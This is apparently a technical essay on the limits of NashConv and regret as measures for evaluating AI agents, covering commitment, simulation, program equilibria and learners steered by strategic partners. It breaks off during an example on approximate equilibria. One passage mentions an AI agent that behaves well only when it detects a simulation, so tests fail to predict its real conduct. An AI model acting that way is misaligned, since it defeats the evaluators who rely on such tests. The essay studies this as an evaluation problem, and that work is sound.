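In matching pennies, the agent averages 0 when both players choose at random. If the opponent can see the agent's coin before choosing, it can always show the winning side, and the agent gets −1. Knowing that the opponent can see its coin doesn't help the agent, because it loses whichever side it shows.

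The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games still holds, because it covers an opponent that knows the agent's policy, in this case that it shows heads half the time, but not how the random choice will turn out. The distinction also matters in Chicken, where a partner that knows only that the agent mixes half and half gets 2 on average whatever it does.

A partner's information advantage can lower an agent's payoff from 0 to −1 in one game and raise it from 2 to 4 in another. In both games, the agent started from a profile with a NashConv of 0.

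### What a leader can gain

Game theorists call the player that commits first the *leader* and the other the *follower*. The leader's *Stackelberg value*, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, is the best payoff it can get by committing to a strategy and letting the follower best-respond:

max over π₁ of u₁(π₁, b(π₁))

Here b(π₁) is the follower's best response to π₁. If the follower has several best responses, the usual convention is that it picks the one that gives the leader the highest payoff. The leader can often ensure this by adjusting its probabilities slightly.

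The leader may commit to a randomized policy. In Chicken, if the leader goes straight with any probability x above 1/2, the follower's best response is to swerve. The leader then gets 3 + x and the follower gets 3 − 2x. With x just over 1/2, the leader gets about 3.5 and the follower gets about 2, which is what the follower gets in the mixed equilibrium. Raising x to 1 gives the leader its Stackelberg value of 4, a gain of about half a point, but lowers the follower's payoff by about one point, to 1.

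Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses a game in which commitment produces an outcome that isn't an equilibrium at all:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Row always gets more from up than from down. Column therefore expects up and chooses left, so both get 1 in the only equilibrium. If Row commits to down, Column does better with right, so Row gets 2 and Column gets 1. If Row commits to choosing down slightly more than half the time, Column still prefers right, and Row gets close to 2.5 while Column gets close to 0.5.

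Conitzer notes that an announcement alone wouldn't work, because Row would want to go back to up. NashConv for down and right is 1, which is what Row would gain by switching. In Chicken, by contrast, once the agent swerves, going straight is the partner's best policy even without the commitment, so NashConv for the outcome doesn't reflect how the players reached it.

*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that when a leader in a two-player game can commit to a random policy, its equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as its Nash equilibrium payoffs in the simultaneous game. They are also at least as high as its payoffs in correlated equilibria, where the players can follow signals. Conitzer explains the intuition for the Nash case, which is that the leader can always commit to its part of its favourite Nash equilibrium. Every action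 the follower used in that equilibrium is still a best response, and at least one of them is as good for the leader as the follower's original mixture. Most of the paper's conclusions no longer hold with three or more players.

How much a leader can gain is the subject of Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014), in *On the value of commitment*. They define the value of commitment as a ratio, the leader's payoff with commitment divided by its payoff without. In an earlier version of the work, Letchford (2013), in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, proves that this ratio has no upper limit, even in games with two players and two actions each that have an obvious solution. One of his examples, with a small number set to 0.01, is

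| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.01, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0.99, 1 |

Up is again always better for Row, so without commitment the players choose up and left, and Row gets 0.01. If Row commits to down, it gets 0.99. Column gets 1 either way.

Row can gain another 0.005, for a payoff of about 0.995, by choosing down only slightly more than half the time. This cuts Column's payoff from 1 to about 0.5, whereas Row's earlier gain of 0.98 left it unchanged. The leader's Stackelberg value is therefore a poor guide to the follower's payoff.

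In road networks where delays grow linearly with traffic, Letchford proves that committing to a route can divide a driver's delay by at most n, the number of drivers, and that some games reach this limit. The upper bound holds because, at worst, every other driver uses every road on the route that would be fastest on an empty network. A driver who best-responds therefore never has more than n times the delay it would have alone, and no commitment can bring its delay below that of driving alone.

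The earlier example with three drivers and six roads shows that the followers can gain as well. In its bad equilibrium, everyone takes the long route and has a delay of 5. If driver 1 publicly commits to the short route, the short route becomes faster for each of the other two, whatever the other one does. Both switch, and everyone's delay falls to 2. Likewise, if one hunter in the Stag Hunt commits to stag, the other's best response is stag, and both get 4 instead of 3.

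A follower is likely to gain when the players agree on which equilibrium is best and need only a reason to expect it, and likely to lose when they want different equilibria. In general, a follower is guaranteed only its security value, and only if it best-responds to the leader's action. That value is 1 in Chicken. In Conitzer's game, it is 0.5 for Column, and Row's best commitment leaves Column with only that amount.

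Some players have to assume that others will watch them. From 2007, Los Angeles International Airport used a program to randomise its vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols, because an attacker might study the schedule before choosing a target. For a broad class of such security games, Conitzer cites a proof that every optimal commitment for the defender is also part of a Nash equilibrium. In this class, a defender's policy from one equilibrium is also in equilibrium with an attacker's policy from any other. Other games may lack either property. In Conitzer's game, the leader's best commitment isn't part of any equilibrium. In Chicken it is, but the drivers will crash if each follows the equilibrium in which they go straight and the other swerves.

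### Partners that can run a copy of the agent

A partner with access to an agent's code can learn what the agent will do before it moves. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up a fixed amount of payoff to simulate the other perfectly, then best-respond to the result.

In the paper's main example, which is about trust, Alice has $100,000 and considers letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit that Alice and Bobble split evenly. If it defects, Bobble keeps all $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects Bobble to defect, so she walks away and neither gains anything.

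If Alice can pay $7,000 to test the assistant first, a second kind of equilibrium appears, in which the assistant defects 7% of the time, and Alice tests it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without testing. Alice is better off by $16,250 on average, and Bobble by $25,000. The simulated player benefits from being readable because nobody could trust it otherwise. But walking away remains an equilibrium, with a NashConv of 0, because Alice has no reason to pay for a test if she already expects a defection.

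More generally, Kovařík and colleagues prove that every equilibrium without randomisation survives when simulation is introduced, unless somebody pays the simulator to use it. If somebody does, the simulator always simulates, and the simulated player becomes the leader. In Chicken, paying the partner to simulate would remove both the mixed equilibrium and the one in which the agent swerves, leaving the agent with a payoff of 4. If simulation is free but unpaid, the partner can still go straight without simulating, and the agent can still swerve.

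Simulation can also hurt both players. In another of their examples, two people can start a business together that pays each of them 100. One of them then protects her savings with a password. If the other can simulate her, he can learn the password and steal the money, so she declines to work with him. Without simulation, they collaborate in an equilibrium with a NashConv of 0. In zero-sum games, a simulator never does worse than the value of the game and the player it simulates never does better, with matching pennies as an extreme case.

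These results assume that the simulation predicts even the agent's random choices, and that the agent can't tell whether it is in a simulation. Kovařík and colleagues think the second condition may be hard to meet as AI agents become more capable. If an agent behaves well only when it detects a simulation, the simulation won't predict how it acts in the real game.

Two agents might also be able to read each other's source code. In a *program equilibrium*, each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as input. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a program could cooperate if the other program is identical to itself and defect otherwise. Two copies would then cooperate, and neither player could gain by submitting a different program. A more flexible program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots also cooperate,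 even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because a theorem in logic guarantees that the required proofs exist.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that neural networks are poorly suited to reading a partner's policy, since one network can't usefully read the millions of numbers that define another. They have language models write policies as ordinary code, read the partner's code, and revise their own in response. This worked in several small coordination games and a cooperative task on a grid, so reading a partner's policy is possible in practice. However, a language model's reading of code is approximate, and formal proofs about arbitrary programs remain out of reach.

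On public blockchains, some participants already read other people's commitments for profit. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how traders submit programs that carry out their trades. Whoever decides the order of the transactions can see these programs, simulate the results, and insert their own trade just before or after. An auctioneer can similarly place a fake bid after seeing all the real ones.

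Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction value an item at 10 and 6 and bid those amounts. Neither can gain by changing their bid, so NashConv is 0, and the winner pays 6 and gains 4. If the auctioneer sees the bids and adds a fake one of 9.99, the winner gains only 0.01. The NashConv of 0 is still correct for the two-bidder game, but that game doesn't include an auctioneer who can act on the bids.

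### A defector that never yields

Testing an agent against a trained opponent may not reveal everything a partner could gain by committing first or knowing more, even though the opponent can learn to exploit such advantages. *Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) compares a trained opponent with one that never gives way.

Six agents share a resource over 100 steps, with one unit available per step. Each agent either claims the unit or yields. A lone claimer gets all of it. If several agents claim, a fraction c goes to waste and they split the rest equally. If nobody claims, the unit goes to the agent that has received least so far. A cooperator facing a single greedy agent gets (1 − c)/2 if it claims and nothing if it yields.

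Savcı trained cooperators to take turns when everyone else did and to contest any greedy agents. Their training opponents came from a growing pool of learned defectors, as in PSRO. Savcı then froze the cooperators and audited them in two ways. In one audit, a new defector learned to maximise its own total. In the other, the defector followed a fixed rule and claimed at every step. The score, ρ, is the defector's share of everything the agents received, divided by a fair share of one sixth. A ρ of 1 is fair, and 6 means the defector took everything.

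| Fraction wasted, c | Cooperator's payoff from contesting | ρ with trained defector | ρ with defector that always claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 1.51 | 2.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.20 | 3.93 |

The last two columns come from separate training runs, so small differences between them mean little. But at c = 0.9 the cooperators look safer than at any other setting when audited with the trained defector, and by far the least safe when audited with the defector that always claims.

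The trained defector had learned to avoid punishment. In the settings where Savcı tracked its behaviour, it claimed almost nothing for the first three quarters of the game, then claimed in about 65% of the remaining steps, when there was little time left to retaliate. The threat of retaliation can't deter a defector that always claims. Savcı describes what the cooperators had learned as deterrence rather than immunity.

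The trained defector could have taken a smaller share than the fixed rule because training missed a better policy, or because ρ measures a share while the defector was trained to maximise its total. At c = 0.9, the six agents together received about 96 of the 100 units when one was the trained defector, whose ρ of 1.20 corresponds to about 19 units. If a defector instead claims at every step and one cooperator contests 96 of those claims, the defector gets 4 + 96 × 0.05 = 8.8 units out of a total of 13.6 for all six agents. Its ρ is then about 3.9, close to the reported figure. This defector's share is more than three times the trained defector's, but it earns less than half as much, and the other five agents get about 5 units between them instead of about 77.

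If the real games looked anything like this, no search for a best response would have found the more damaging policy, because that policy also hurts the defector. Deviation gains have the same limitation, because a partner that is committed or faulty may not make the change that benefits it most.

The experiment used one simple game, with five training runs per setting in the second audit, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other environments. But the difference between the audits grew steadily with c, as one would expect if contesting becomes less worthwhile for cooperators as c rises.

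### Every possible signal

An evaluator often doesn't know what a partner will know, but can look for bounds that hold whatever the players know. A correlated equilibrium, as Conitzer explains, is a Nash equilibrium of the same game with signals added, such as a traffic light that both drivers see or a private message to each. The set of all correlated equilibria therefore contains every equilibrium outcome that any system of signals could produce. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris extended this approach to games where the players are also uncertain about the payoffs. They characterise the outcomes that can arise when players have at least a given minimum of information, whatever else they know.

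For Chicken, the bounds are easy to find. Let p be the probability that both drivers swerve, q that only the agent swerves, r that only the partner swerves, and z that they crash. An agent whose signal is to swerve gets 3p + q by obeying and 4p by going straight, so it obeys if q ≥ p. The other three conditions are r ≥ z, r ≥ p and q ≥ z. The agent's payoff is 3p + q + 4r. Because the probabilities sum to 1, this equals

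1 + 2p + 3r − z

and since r ≥ z, it can't be less than 1. It can be as high as 4. The total for both players can be anywhere between 3⅓ and 5⅓, while the three Nash equilibria have totals of 4, 5 and 5. Signals can thus make the players worse off together than any equilibrium without them.

These bounds are more informative than a single NashConv value, but they assume that each player responds optimally to what it knows. They therefore don't cover the agent in the Chicken table that kept mixing against a committed partner and got 0.5, which is below the range. They also don't cover a partner that sees the agent's move. In matching pennies, every correlated equilibrium gives both players 0, but a player whose coin is visible gets −1. The signals in this approach arrive before anyone moves, so a partner can use them to learn about the situation but not to react to the agent's move.

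### Writing the advantage into the game

A game theorist could reply that none of these examples counts against NashConv, because a game's definition includes who moves first and who sees what. If a partner can commit or observe, the evaluator has computed NashConv for the wrong game and should recompute it for a game that includes those abilities.

The best policy to commit to in one game is an equilibrium policy in a larger game that has the commitment as its first move. Conitzer discusses this view at length and accepts it, within limits. Enlarging the game can also expose a weakness. Suppose we change matching pennies so that the opponent sees the agent's coin before choosing. If both players still choose at random, the opponent could gain 1 by using what it sees, so NashConv rises from 0 to 1.

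The same change to Chicken raises NashConv from 0 to 0.5, because a partner that uses what it sees gets 2.5 instead of 2. The agent also gains 0.5 when the partner does this, whereas in matching pennies it loses 1. A positive NashConv shows that the partner has a reason to change its behaviour, but one has to check the agent's payoff to see whether that change helps or hurts the agent.

The larger game can also be awkward to work with, because a leader that can commit to any mixture of its actions has infinitely many opening moves. Even if the leader has only ten actions and must choose probabilities in steps of one tenth, it has 92,378 possible commitments. Conitzer points out that one can avoid this by solving one small optimisation problem in the original game for each of the follower's actions. That method finds the leader's Stackelberg value without computing NashConv for the larger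 game.

The larger game usually has additional equilibria, including some in which the agent gives way. If the partner in Chicken sees the agent's move but its policy is to go straight regardless, the agent's best response is to swerve, so it gets 1 even though it moves first. Neither player can gain by switching, so NashConv is 0. One can dismiss this equilibrium because it rests on a threat the partner wouldn't carry out, since it would rather swerve than crash if the agent did go straight. But NashConv doesn't distinguish such threats from ones a player would carry out.

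Other equilibria of this kind need no empty threat. Suppose that the partner must choose at the same time as the agent but can first give up 0.1 of its payoff to simulate the agent, as in the model of Kovařík and colleagues. The original mixed equilibrium disappears, because simulating would raise the partner's payoff from 2 to 2.4. A new equilibrium replaces it, in which the agent goes straight one time in ten, and the partner simulates a quarter of the time and otherwise goes straight without looking. The agent gets 1 from either action, and the partner gets 3.6 from either going straight or simulating, after subtracting the 0.1. NashConv is 0 in both games, but the agent's payoff has fallen from 2 to 1.

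The problem remains when both drivers can commit. Suppose each can lock its wheel at the start, without knowing whether the other will. If only one does, the other swerves. If neither does, they play the mixed equilibrium and average 2 each. If both do, they crash. When the other driver locks its wheel with probability k, locking earns an average of 4(1 − k) and waiting earns 2 − k. These are equal at k = 2/3, so there is an equilibrium in which both drivers lock with that probability. Each then averages 4/3, less than the 2 they averaged when neither could commit.

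Promises of payment can cause a similar problem. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) cites a result by Jackson and Wilkie about players who can promise before a game to pay each other depending on the outcome. Unlimited simultaneous promises can lead to inefficient equilibria even if the original game had an efficient one, because each player uses its promises to reshape the game in its own favour.

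If the players can read each other's programs, the range of equilibria is as wide as it is for patient players in a repeated game, which is why Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) call their result on conditional commitments a folk theorem. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent could submit a program that cooperates with one particular partner program and defects against all others. That partner program defects half the time against the agent's program and always against any other. The agent averages 1.5 and the partner 4. Either player would get at most 1 by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then always defect, so NashConv is 0. If the agent always cooperates and the partner defects half the time in the original game, the payoffs are the same but NashConv is 2.5.

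## Learning agents with low regret

Most of the agents in the examples so far kept one policy throughout. If an agent keeps learning while it plays, there may be no single profile for which to compute NashConv. Researchers usually judge such an agent by its *regret*, which is how much more it would have earned over the past rounds with the best single fixed action. Regret is the same kind of quantity as a deviation gain, and a partner can still steer a learner with almost no regret to the outcome the partner prefers.

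### Deviation gains over a history of play

Suppose the players repeat a game for T rounds and use the profile πᵗ in round t. Player i's average regret is

Rᵢ = (1/T) [ max over a of Σₜ uᵢ(a, π₋ᵢᵗ) − Σₜ uᵢ(πᵗ) ]

This is the formula for a deviation gain, with a history of play in place of a single profile. The other players' past behaviour stays fixed, as their policies do in NashConv. If the players use the same profile in every round, each player's average regret equals its deviation gain, and the average regrets add up to NashConv. If play changes from round to round, regret can be negative, as *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) notes, because an agent that adapts can do better than any fixed action.

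An algorithm is *no-regret* if its average regret shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the other players do. A standard example is exponential weights, also called multiplicative weights, which makes an action more likely the more it would have earned so far. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that, with k actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, this algorithm's average regret after T rounds is at most 2√(ln k / T), or about 0.02 for three actions and 10,000 rounds.

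In two-player zero-sum games, low regret implies low NashConv for the players' average policies over the whole history. NashConv for these policies is the sum of the two best-response payoffs, and each best-response payoff equals the player's average payoff during play plus its average regret. The average payoffs cancel because the game is zero-sum, so NashConv equals the sum of the two average regrets. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) describes this route to equilibrium and warns that it doesn't extend to general-sum games.

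One of Hartline's examples shows how badly it can fail. In this version of rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and a tie scores −6 for both players. Suppose Row alternates between playing paper against scissors and scissors against paper. Each player wins half the time and averages 0. Always playing rock would also have averaged 0, and always playing either of the other actions would have done worse, so neither player has any regret. But their average policies choose paper half the time and scissors half the time. If they played those policies independently, they would tie half the time and average −3 per round, and either could raise their own average to 0 by always playing rock.

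Hartline also describes two players who take turns switching to their best response and so cycle repeatedly through all six combinations that aren't ties.

| Play | Average regret, each player | NashConv in every round | NashConv of the average policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating paper and scissors | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Cycling through all six combinations | −2 | 2 | 0 |

If every player's average regret is small, the record of joint play is close to a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a distribution over combinations of actions in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. *The concentration game* (2026) describes the distance from this condition as the largest gain any single player could have made by deviating. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning* (2025) states that when this distance is zero, the joint play is a Nash equilibrium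 if it splits into separate policies, one for each player. The joint play in the alternating example doesn't split this way, because each player's action depends on whose turn it is to win.

### What the learner is guaranteed

A no-regret learner's average payoff is at least its security value minus its average regret against any partner, because the best fixed action in hindsight earns at least the security value. An equilibrium policy can lack this robustness. In Aumann's game, Row's equilibrium policy guaranteed only 2, but a no-regret learner in Row's seat would average nearly 3 or more whatever Column did.

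A learner with low regret can rarely cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it earns at least 1 less in each round by cooperating than it would by defecting, so a learner with an average regret of r can cooperate in at most a fraction r of the rounds. Two patient grim-trigger players cooperate in every round and have an average regret of 2 each, although their NashConv in the repeated game is 0. The regret calculation holds the partner's past moves fixed, so it ignores the retaliation that a deviation would bring.

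### A leader facing a learner

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) found that a player who knows its partner is a no-regret learner can secure nearly its Stackelberg value (the most it could get by committing to a strategy first) per round, without knowing which no-regret algorithm the partner uses.

In Chicken, for example, suppose the partner goes straight in every round. Whenever the learner goes straight too, it gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by swerving, so a learner with an average regret of r can do this in at most a fraction r of the rounds. In the other rounds it swerves and the partner gets 4. The partner therefore averages at least 4(1 − r), and the learner averages about 1, just as when the partner locks its steering wheel. A learner that kept going straight would have an average regret of about 1, so a no-regret algorithm cannot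 avoid this outcome.

In other games, the leader repeats its best commitment, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is better for the learner than any other by some margin. Every round in which the learner responds differently adds at least that margin to its regret, so a learner with low regret does this in few rounds. The adjustment is possible as long as no other strategy does at least as well for the learner as the wanted response against everything the leader could do.

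In a constant-sum game, this is also the most the leader can get. Averaged over the whole history, the leader's actions form a mixed strategy. The learner's best fixed action against that strategy would have held the leader to the value of the game or less. The learner did at most r worse than that action, so the leader averages at most the value plus r.

Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024) point out in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* that even here, r can matter over a limited number of rounds. Suppose an exponential-weights learner tries to match its opponent in matching pennies, and the opponent alternates heads and tails. After each heads, the learner is slightly more likely to play heads, but the opponent plays tails. With a learning rate of η, the opponent wins tanh(η)/2 per round on average, or about 0.05 for η = 0.1. Learners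 normally use lower rates in longer games, so this per-round advantage shrinks.

### Switching halfway

Deng and colleagues proved that in some general-sum games, a leader can do better than its Stackelberg value against a *mean-based* learner by changing its behaviour over time. A mean-based learner rarely plays an action whose total past payoff is well behind another's. If an action's total trails another's by more than γT, where T is the number of rounds, a γ-mean-based learner plays it with probability at most γ, and γ must shrink to zero as T grows. Exponential weights and several other common no-regret algorithms are mean-based.

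Their proof uses the following game, which Hartline also works through. The leader chooses the row, its payoff is listed first, and ε is a small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like the outcome (down, right), where it gets 2. But if it commits to playing down more than half the time, the learner's best response is middle, and the leader gets −2. If it plays down half the time or less, no response gives it more than 0 on average. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

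Now suppose that the game lasts 1,000 rounds, ε is 0.1, and the leader plays up for the first 500 rounds and down for the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the learner always play the action with the highest total so far, moving on as soon as another catches up. These are the totals that each action would have earned the learner:

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Learner's next choice |
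|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | (end) |

From round 551 onwards, middle would earn the learner 1 per round, while right earns it nothing. But middle starts 450 points behind because of its low payoffs in the first half and only catches up as the game ends, so the learner keeps playing right. The leader collects 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 over the whole game. With a smaller ε and more rounds, the average approaches 1. A real mean-based learner shifts its probabilities gradually instead of all at once, but this makes no difference in the long run.

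The learner's regret is zero. It earned 50 in the first half, lost 50 before it switched, and then earned nothing, for a total of 0. Always playing middle or always playing right would also have earned 0, and always playing left would have earned −450.

Against a leader that committed to choosing up and down equally often, the learner's payoff would also have been 0, so it lost nothing by comparison. In other games, the learner loses a lot by being steered. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) cites a result by Braverman and colleagues that the seller in a repeated auction can take the full value of the items from a bidder that uses certain low-regret algorithms.

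Finding the best way to steer a learner can be computationally hard. Assos and colleagues studied a learner that always plays the action that has done best so far, and proved that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the leader's best total in every game, unless P = NP. But their proof uses games with fewer rounds than actions, and a leader can profit without the best plan, since switching halfway is easy and works against every mean-based learner.

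### Swap regret

A learner can protect itself by looking for patterns in its mistakes. *Swap regret* is how much more it would have earned by applying the best replacement rule to its past actions, such as "whenever I played right, play middle instead". Ordinary regret counts only rules that replace every action with the same one. In the halfway example, the learner would have earned another 450 points by replacing right with middle, so its swap regret is 0.45 per round although its ordinary regret is zero.

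A *no-swap-regret* learner is one whose average swap regret shrinks to zero, whatever the other players do. Deng and colleagues proved that a leader can't average more than its Stackelberg value against such a learner in the long run. We can see this by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played right, for example, the leader used some average mix of up and down. Right must be close to a best response to that mix, because otherwise the learner would have gained a lot by playing another action in those rounds. The Stackelberg value is the most a leader can get from any mix to which the learner best-responds, so the leader averages at most about that much in each group of rounds, and therefore overall.

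In the halfway game, a no-swap-regret learner that switched to right would judge that action only by the rounds in which it played right. Middle would look better almost immediately, and the leader would get −2.

If the learner has only two actions, ordinary regret is enough. It covers every replacement rule except exchanging the two actions, and the gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from always playing one and always playing the other. A partner in Chicken therefore has no reason to vary its play, because doing so can't raise its average above 4.

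No-swap-regret algorithms are practical for games of moderate size. A construction by Blum and Mansour runs a separate no-regret algorithm for each action. Each copy learns what to play in place of its action, and the learner plays a mixed strategy that these replacements leave unchanged.

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) showed in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that a learner needs low swap regret to be protected in every game. Given any history in which an algorithm has total swap regret S, they construct a game in which a leader earns S/2 more than its Stackelberg value. They set the leader's payoff in each round to half of what the learner would gain by following the best replacement rule. A learner that best-responds to a fixed mixed strategy gains nothing from replacements, so the leader's Stackelberg value is at most 0, but the leader can earn S/2 by recreating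 the original history.

Even complete success at this only holds the leader to its Stackelberg value, which leaves the learner no better off in Chicken.

### Small regret and large influence

The limit on the leader applies when swap regret has vanished. Before that, the leader can get up to C × r more than its Stackelberg value, where r is the learner's average swap regret and C is a constant that depends on the game. Hartline gives an example in which C is as large as one likes:

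| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 0, ε |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The leader earns something only if it plays up and the follower plays left. But if the leader ever plays up, the follower prefers right, so the leader's Stackelberg value is 0. Now suppose the follower tolerates an average regret of r ≤ ε. The leader can play up in a fraction r/ε of the rounds while the follower stays with left. The follower gives up ε in each of those rounds, for an average regret of r, and the leader earns an average of r/ε.

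With ε = 0.01, an average regret of 0.001 for the follower allows the leader a payoff of 0.1 per round, and an average regret of 0.01 allows the leader a payoff of 1, the highest in the game. Suppose this situation is part of a larger game in which the follower's payoffs range from 0 to 1, and the follower uses exponential weights with two actions. The bound given earlier would then guarantee an average regret of 0.001 only after about 2.8 million rounds.

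The follower loses only r, so its regret accurately measures its own loss. However, regret is a poor guide to how much the leader gained by influencing the follower, because the two players' payoffs are on different scales. In a constant-sum game, the leader's extra payoff is at most r.

### Two learners and one leader

With more than one learner, protecting each separately isn't enough. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two learners and a leader each choose 0 or 1. Each learner earns 1 if it matches the leader, and the leader earns 1 if the two learners choose differently.

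Both learners use Blum and Mansour's no-swap-regret algorithm and see the same history, so they choose 1 with the same probability p, but they randomise independently. They differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. By alternating 0 and 1, the leader keeps p very close to 1/2, so its average payoff is almost 1/2. If it tossed a fair coin in every round instead, chance imbalances between 0s and 1s would move p away from 1/2, and the learners would agree more often. Any other fixed mix has the same problem.

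The leader therefore gains by varying its behaviour in a planned way, even though each learner has vanishing swap regret. Collina and colleagues prove a gain of only about 0.00001 per round, but it doesn't shrink as the game gets longer. They compare the leader's payoff with that of the best fixed mixed strategy against these particular learners, so the example doesn't show a leader exceeding its Stackelberg value.

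They also construct algorithms that protect the learners jointly as long as all the learners follow them. These algorithms have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, which is impractical in large games. Collina and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, efficient algorithms can't give the same protection in every game. In that proof, the leader's best available payoff equals the larger of the two learners' deviation gains, so the learners can keep it near 0 only by finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of their own game.

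### Learners with private information

Private information creates another gap. Suppose a bidder learns its value for an item before each auction but the seller doesn't, and the bidder runs a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each possible value. Mansour and colleagues show that in some games of this kind, a leader can still beat its Stackelberg value against such a learner. The leader's payoff is at most what it could get if it knew the learner's private information and could make a different commitment for each case. That limit may be much higher than what the leader could get by committing without the information.

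"Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games" defines a stronger condition, low polytope swap regret, which is enough to keep the leader from earning more than its Stackelberg value. Polytope swap regret measures how much the learner could have gained by replacing entire plans, such as a bid for every possible value. The number of plans grows exponentially with the number of possible values, and so does the running time of the paper's algorithm.

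*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a learner that can see the leader's actions. The condition also covers games with several moves in sequence, such as poker and bargaining, and is based on *profile swap regret*. To compute this, one splits the average record of joint play into pairs of policies, one for each player, and adds up how much the learner would gain in each pair by best-responding to the leader's policy. The profile swap regret is the smallest total across all such splits.

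Efficient algorithms can keep this quantity low, but computing it from a given record of play is NP-hard. A developer can therefore build an agent that is guaranteed to keep it low, but an outside evaluator who has only the agent's record may have no practical way to check that it is low.

### Partners that adapt within a game

A neural network can also adapt without further training if its input includes the history of the current game. It can infer what kind of partner it faces and change its behaviour accordingly. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether other agents can learn to take advantage of this adaptation in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*.

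The agents played 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator got −1. Training began with a small recurrent network playing against a wide range of simple players. Each simple player had five fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The network learned to identify its partner's rule during the game and switch to a best response.

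They then froze this network and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned *extortion*, making cooperation the network's best reply while keeping the larger share of the payoffs for itself. The zero-determinant strategies that Press and Dyson described in 2012 do something similar by a fixed rule. When trained with a method that simulates the next 15 rounds before choosing an action, the extorting agent earned about 0.9 per round. With A2C it earned about 1.25, more than mutual cooperation pays. Given the game's payoffs, its partner can't have averaged more than 0.5 in that case.

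When Weis and colleagues trained two extorting agents against each other, each made the other more cooperative. With A2C, some pairs later returned to mutual defection.

In the main experiment, each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against randomly chosen simple players, without being told which kind of opponent it faced. Weis and colleagues also ran two versions of the experiment, each with one element removed.

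| Training partners | Information about the partner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agents and simple players | None | Cooperation |
| Learning agents and simple players | Simple player's rule, or a marker for a learning agent | Mutual defection |
| Another learning agent only | None | Mutual defection |

Their explanation is that the simple players force an agent to adapt during the game. This lets other learning agents extort it, which gives them a reason to do something other than defect. An agent that already knows its partner's rule, or never meets the simple players, has no need to adapt, so nothing draws the pair away from defection. The steps they tested separately fit this explanation well. The third version is a less clean comparison for the method that simulates future rounds, because they also changed the data on which its network first learned to predict the game.

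If two agents cooperate in all 100 rounds, each could gain 1 by defecting in the last round, so their NashConv over the whole game is at least 2. Two agents that always defect have a NashConv of 0. The version of the training that produced cooperation therefore ended further from equilibrium than the versions that didn't.

Weis and colleagues suggest that the same process could lead large language models to cooperate, because these models already train on varied material and adapt to what they read. This is still a conjecture, since their experiments used small networks in one two-action game. The network they showed could be extorted had trained only against simple players. A stricter test of the final cooperative agents would be to freeze one of them too and train a new agent to exploit it.

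## Small values and estimated values

Trained agents rarely reach a NashConv of exactly 0. Researchers usually stop when the value is small, partly because exact equilibria are hard to find. *On the Complexity of Approximating a Nash Equilibrium* (2013) recounts how theorists turned to approximate equilibria after others had shown that computing an exact one is intractable in general. In large games, the value researchers report is often an estimate.

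### Close to zero, far from equilibrium

*OpenSpiel* (Lanctot et al.) notes that the worst-case guarantee in two-player zero-sum games also covers approximate equilibria. In these games, a small NashConv is therefore nearly as good as 0.

General-sum games offer no such assurance. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that payoffs in an ε-equilibrium can be very different from those in a true equilibrium. The following game is an example:

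| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 1.01, 1 | 100, 100 |

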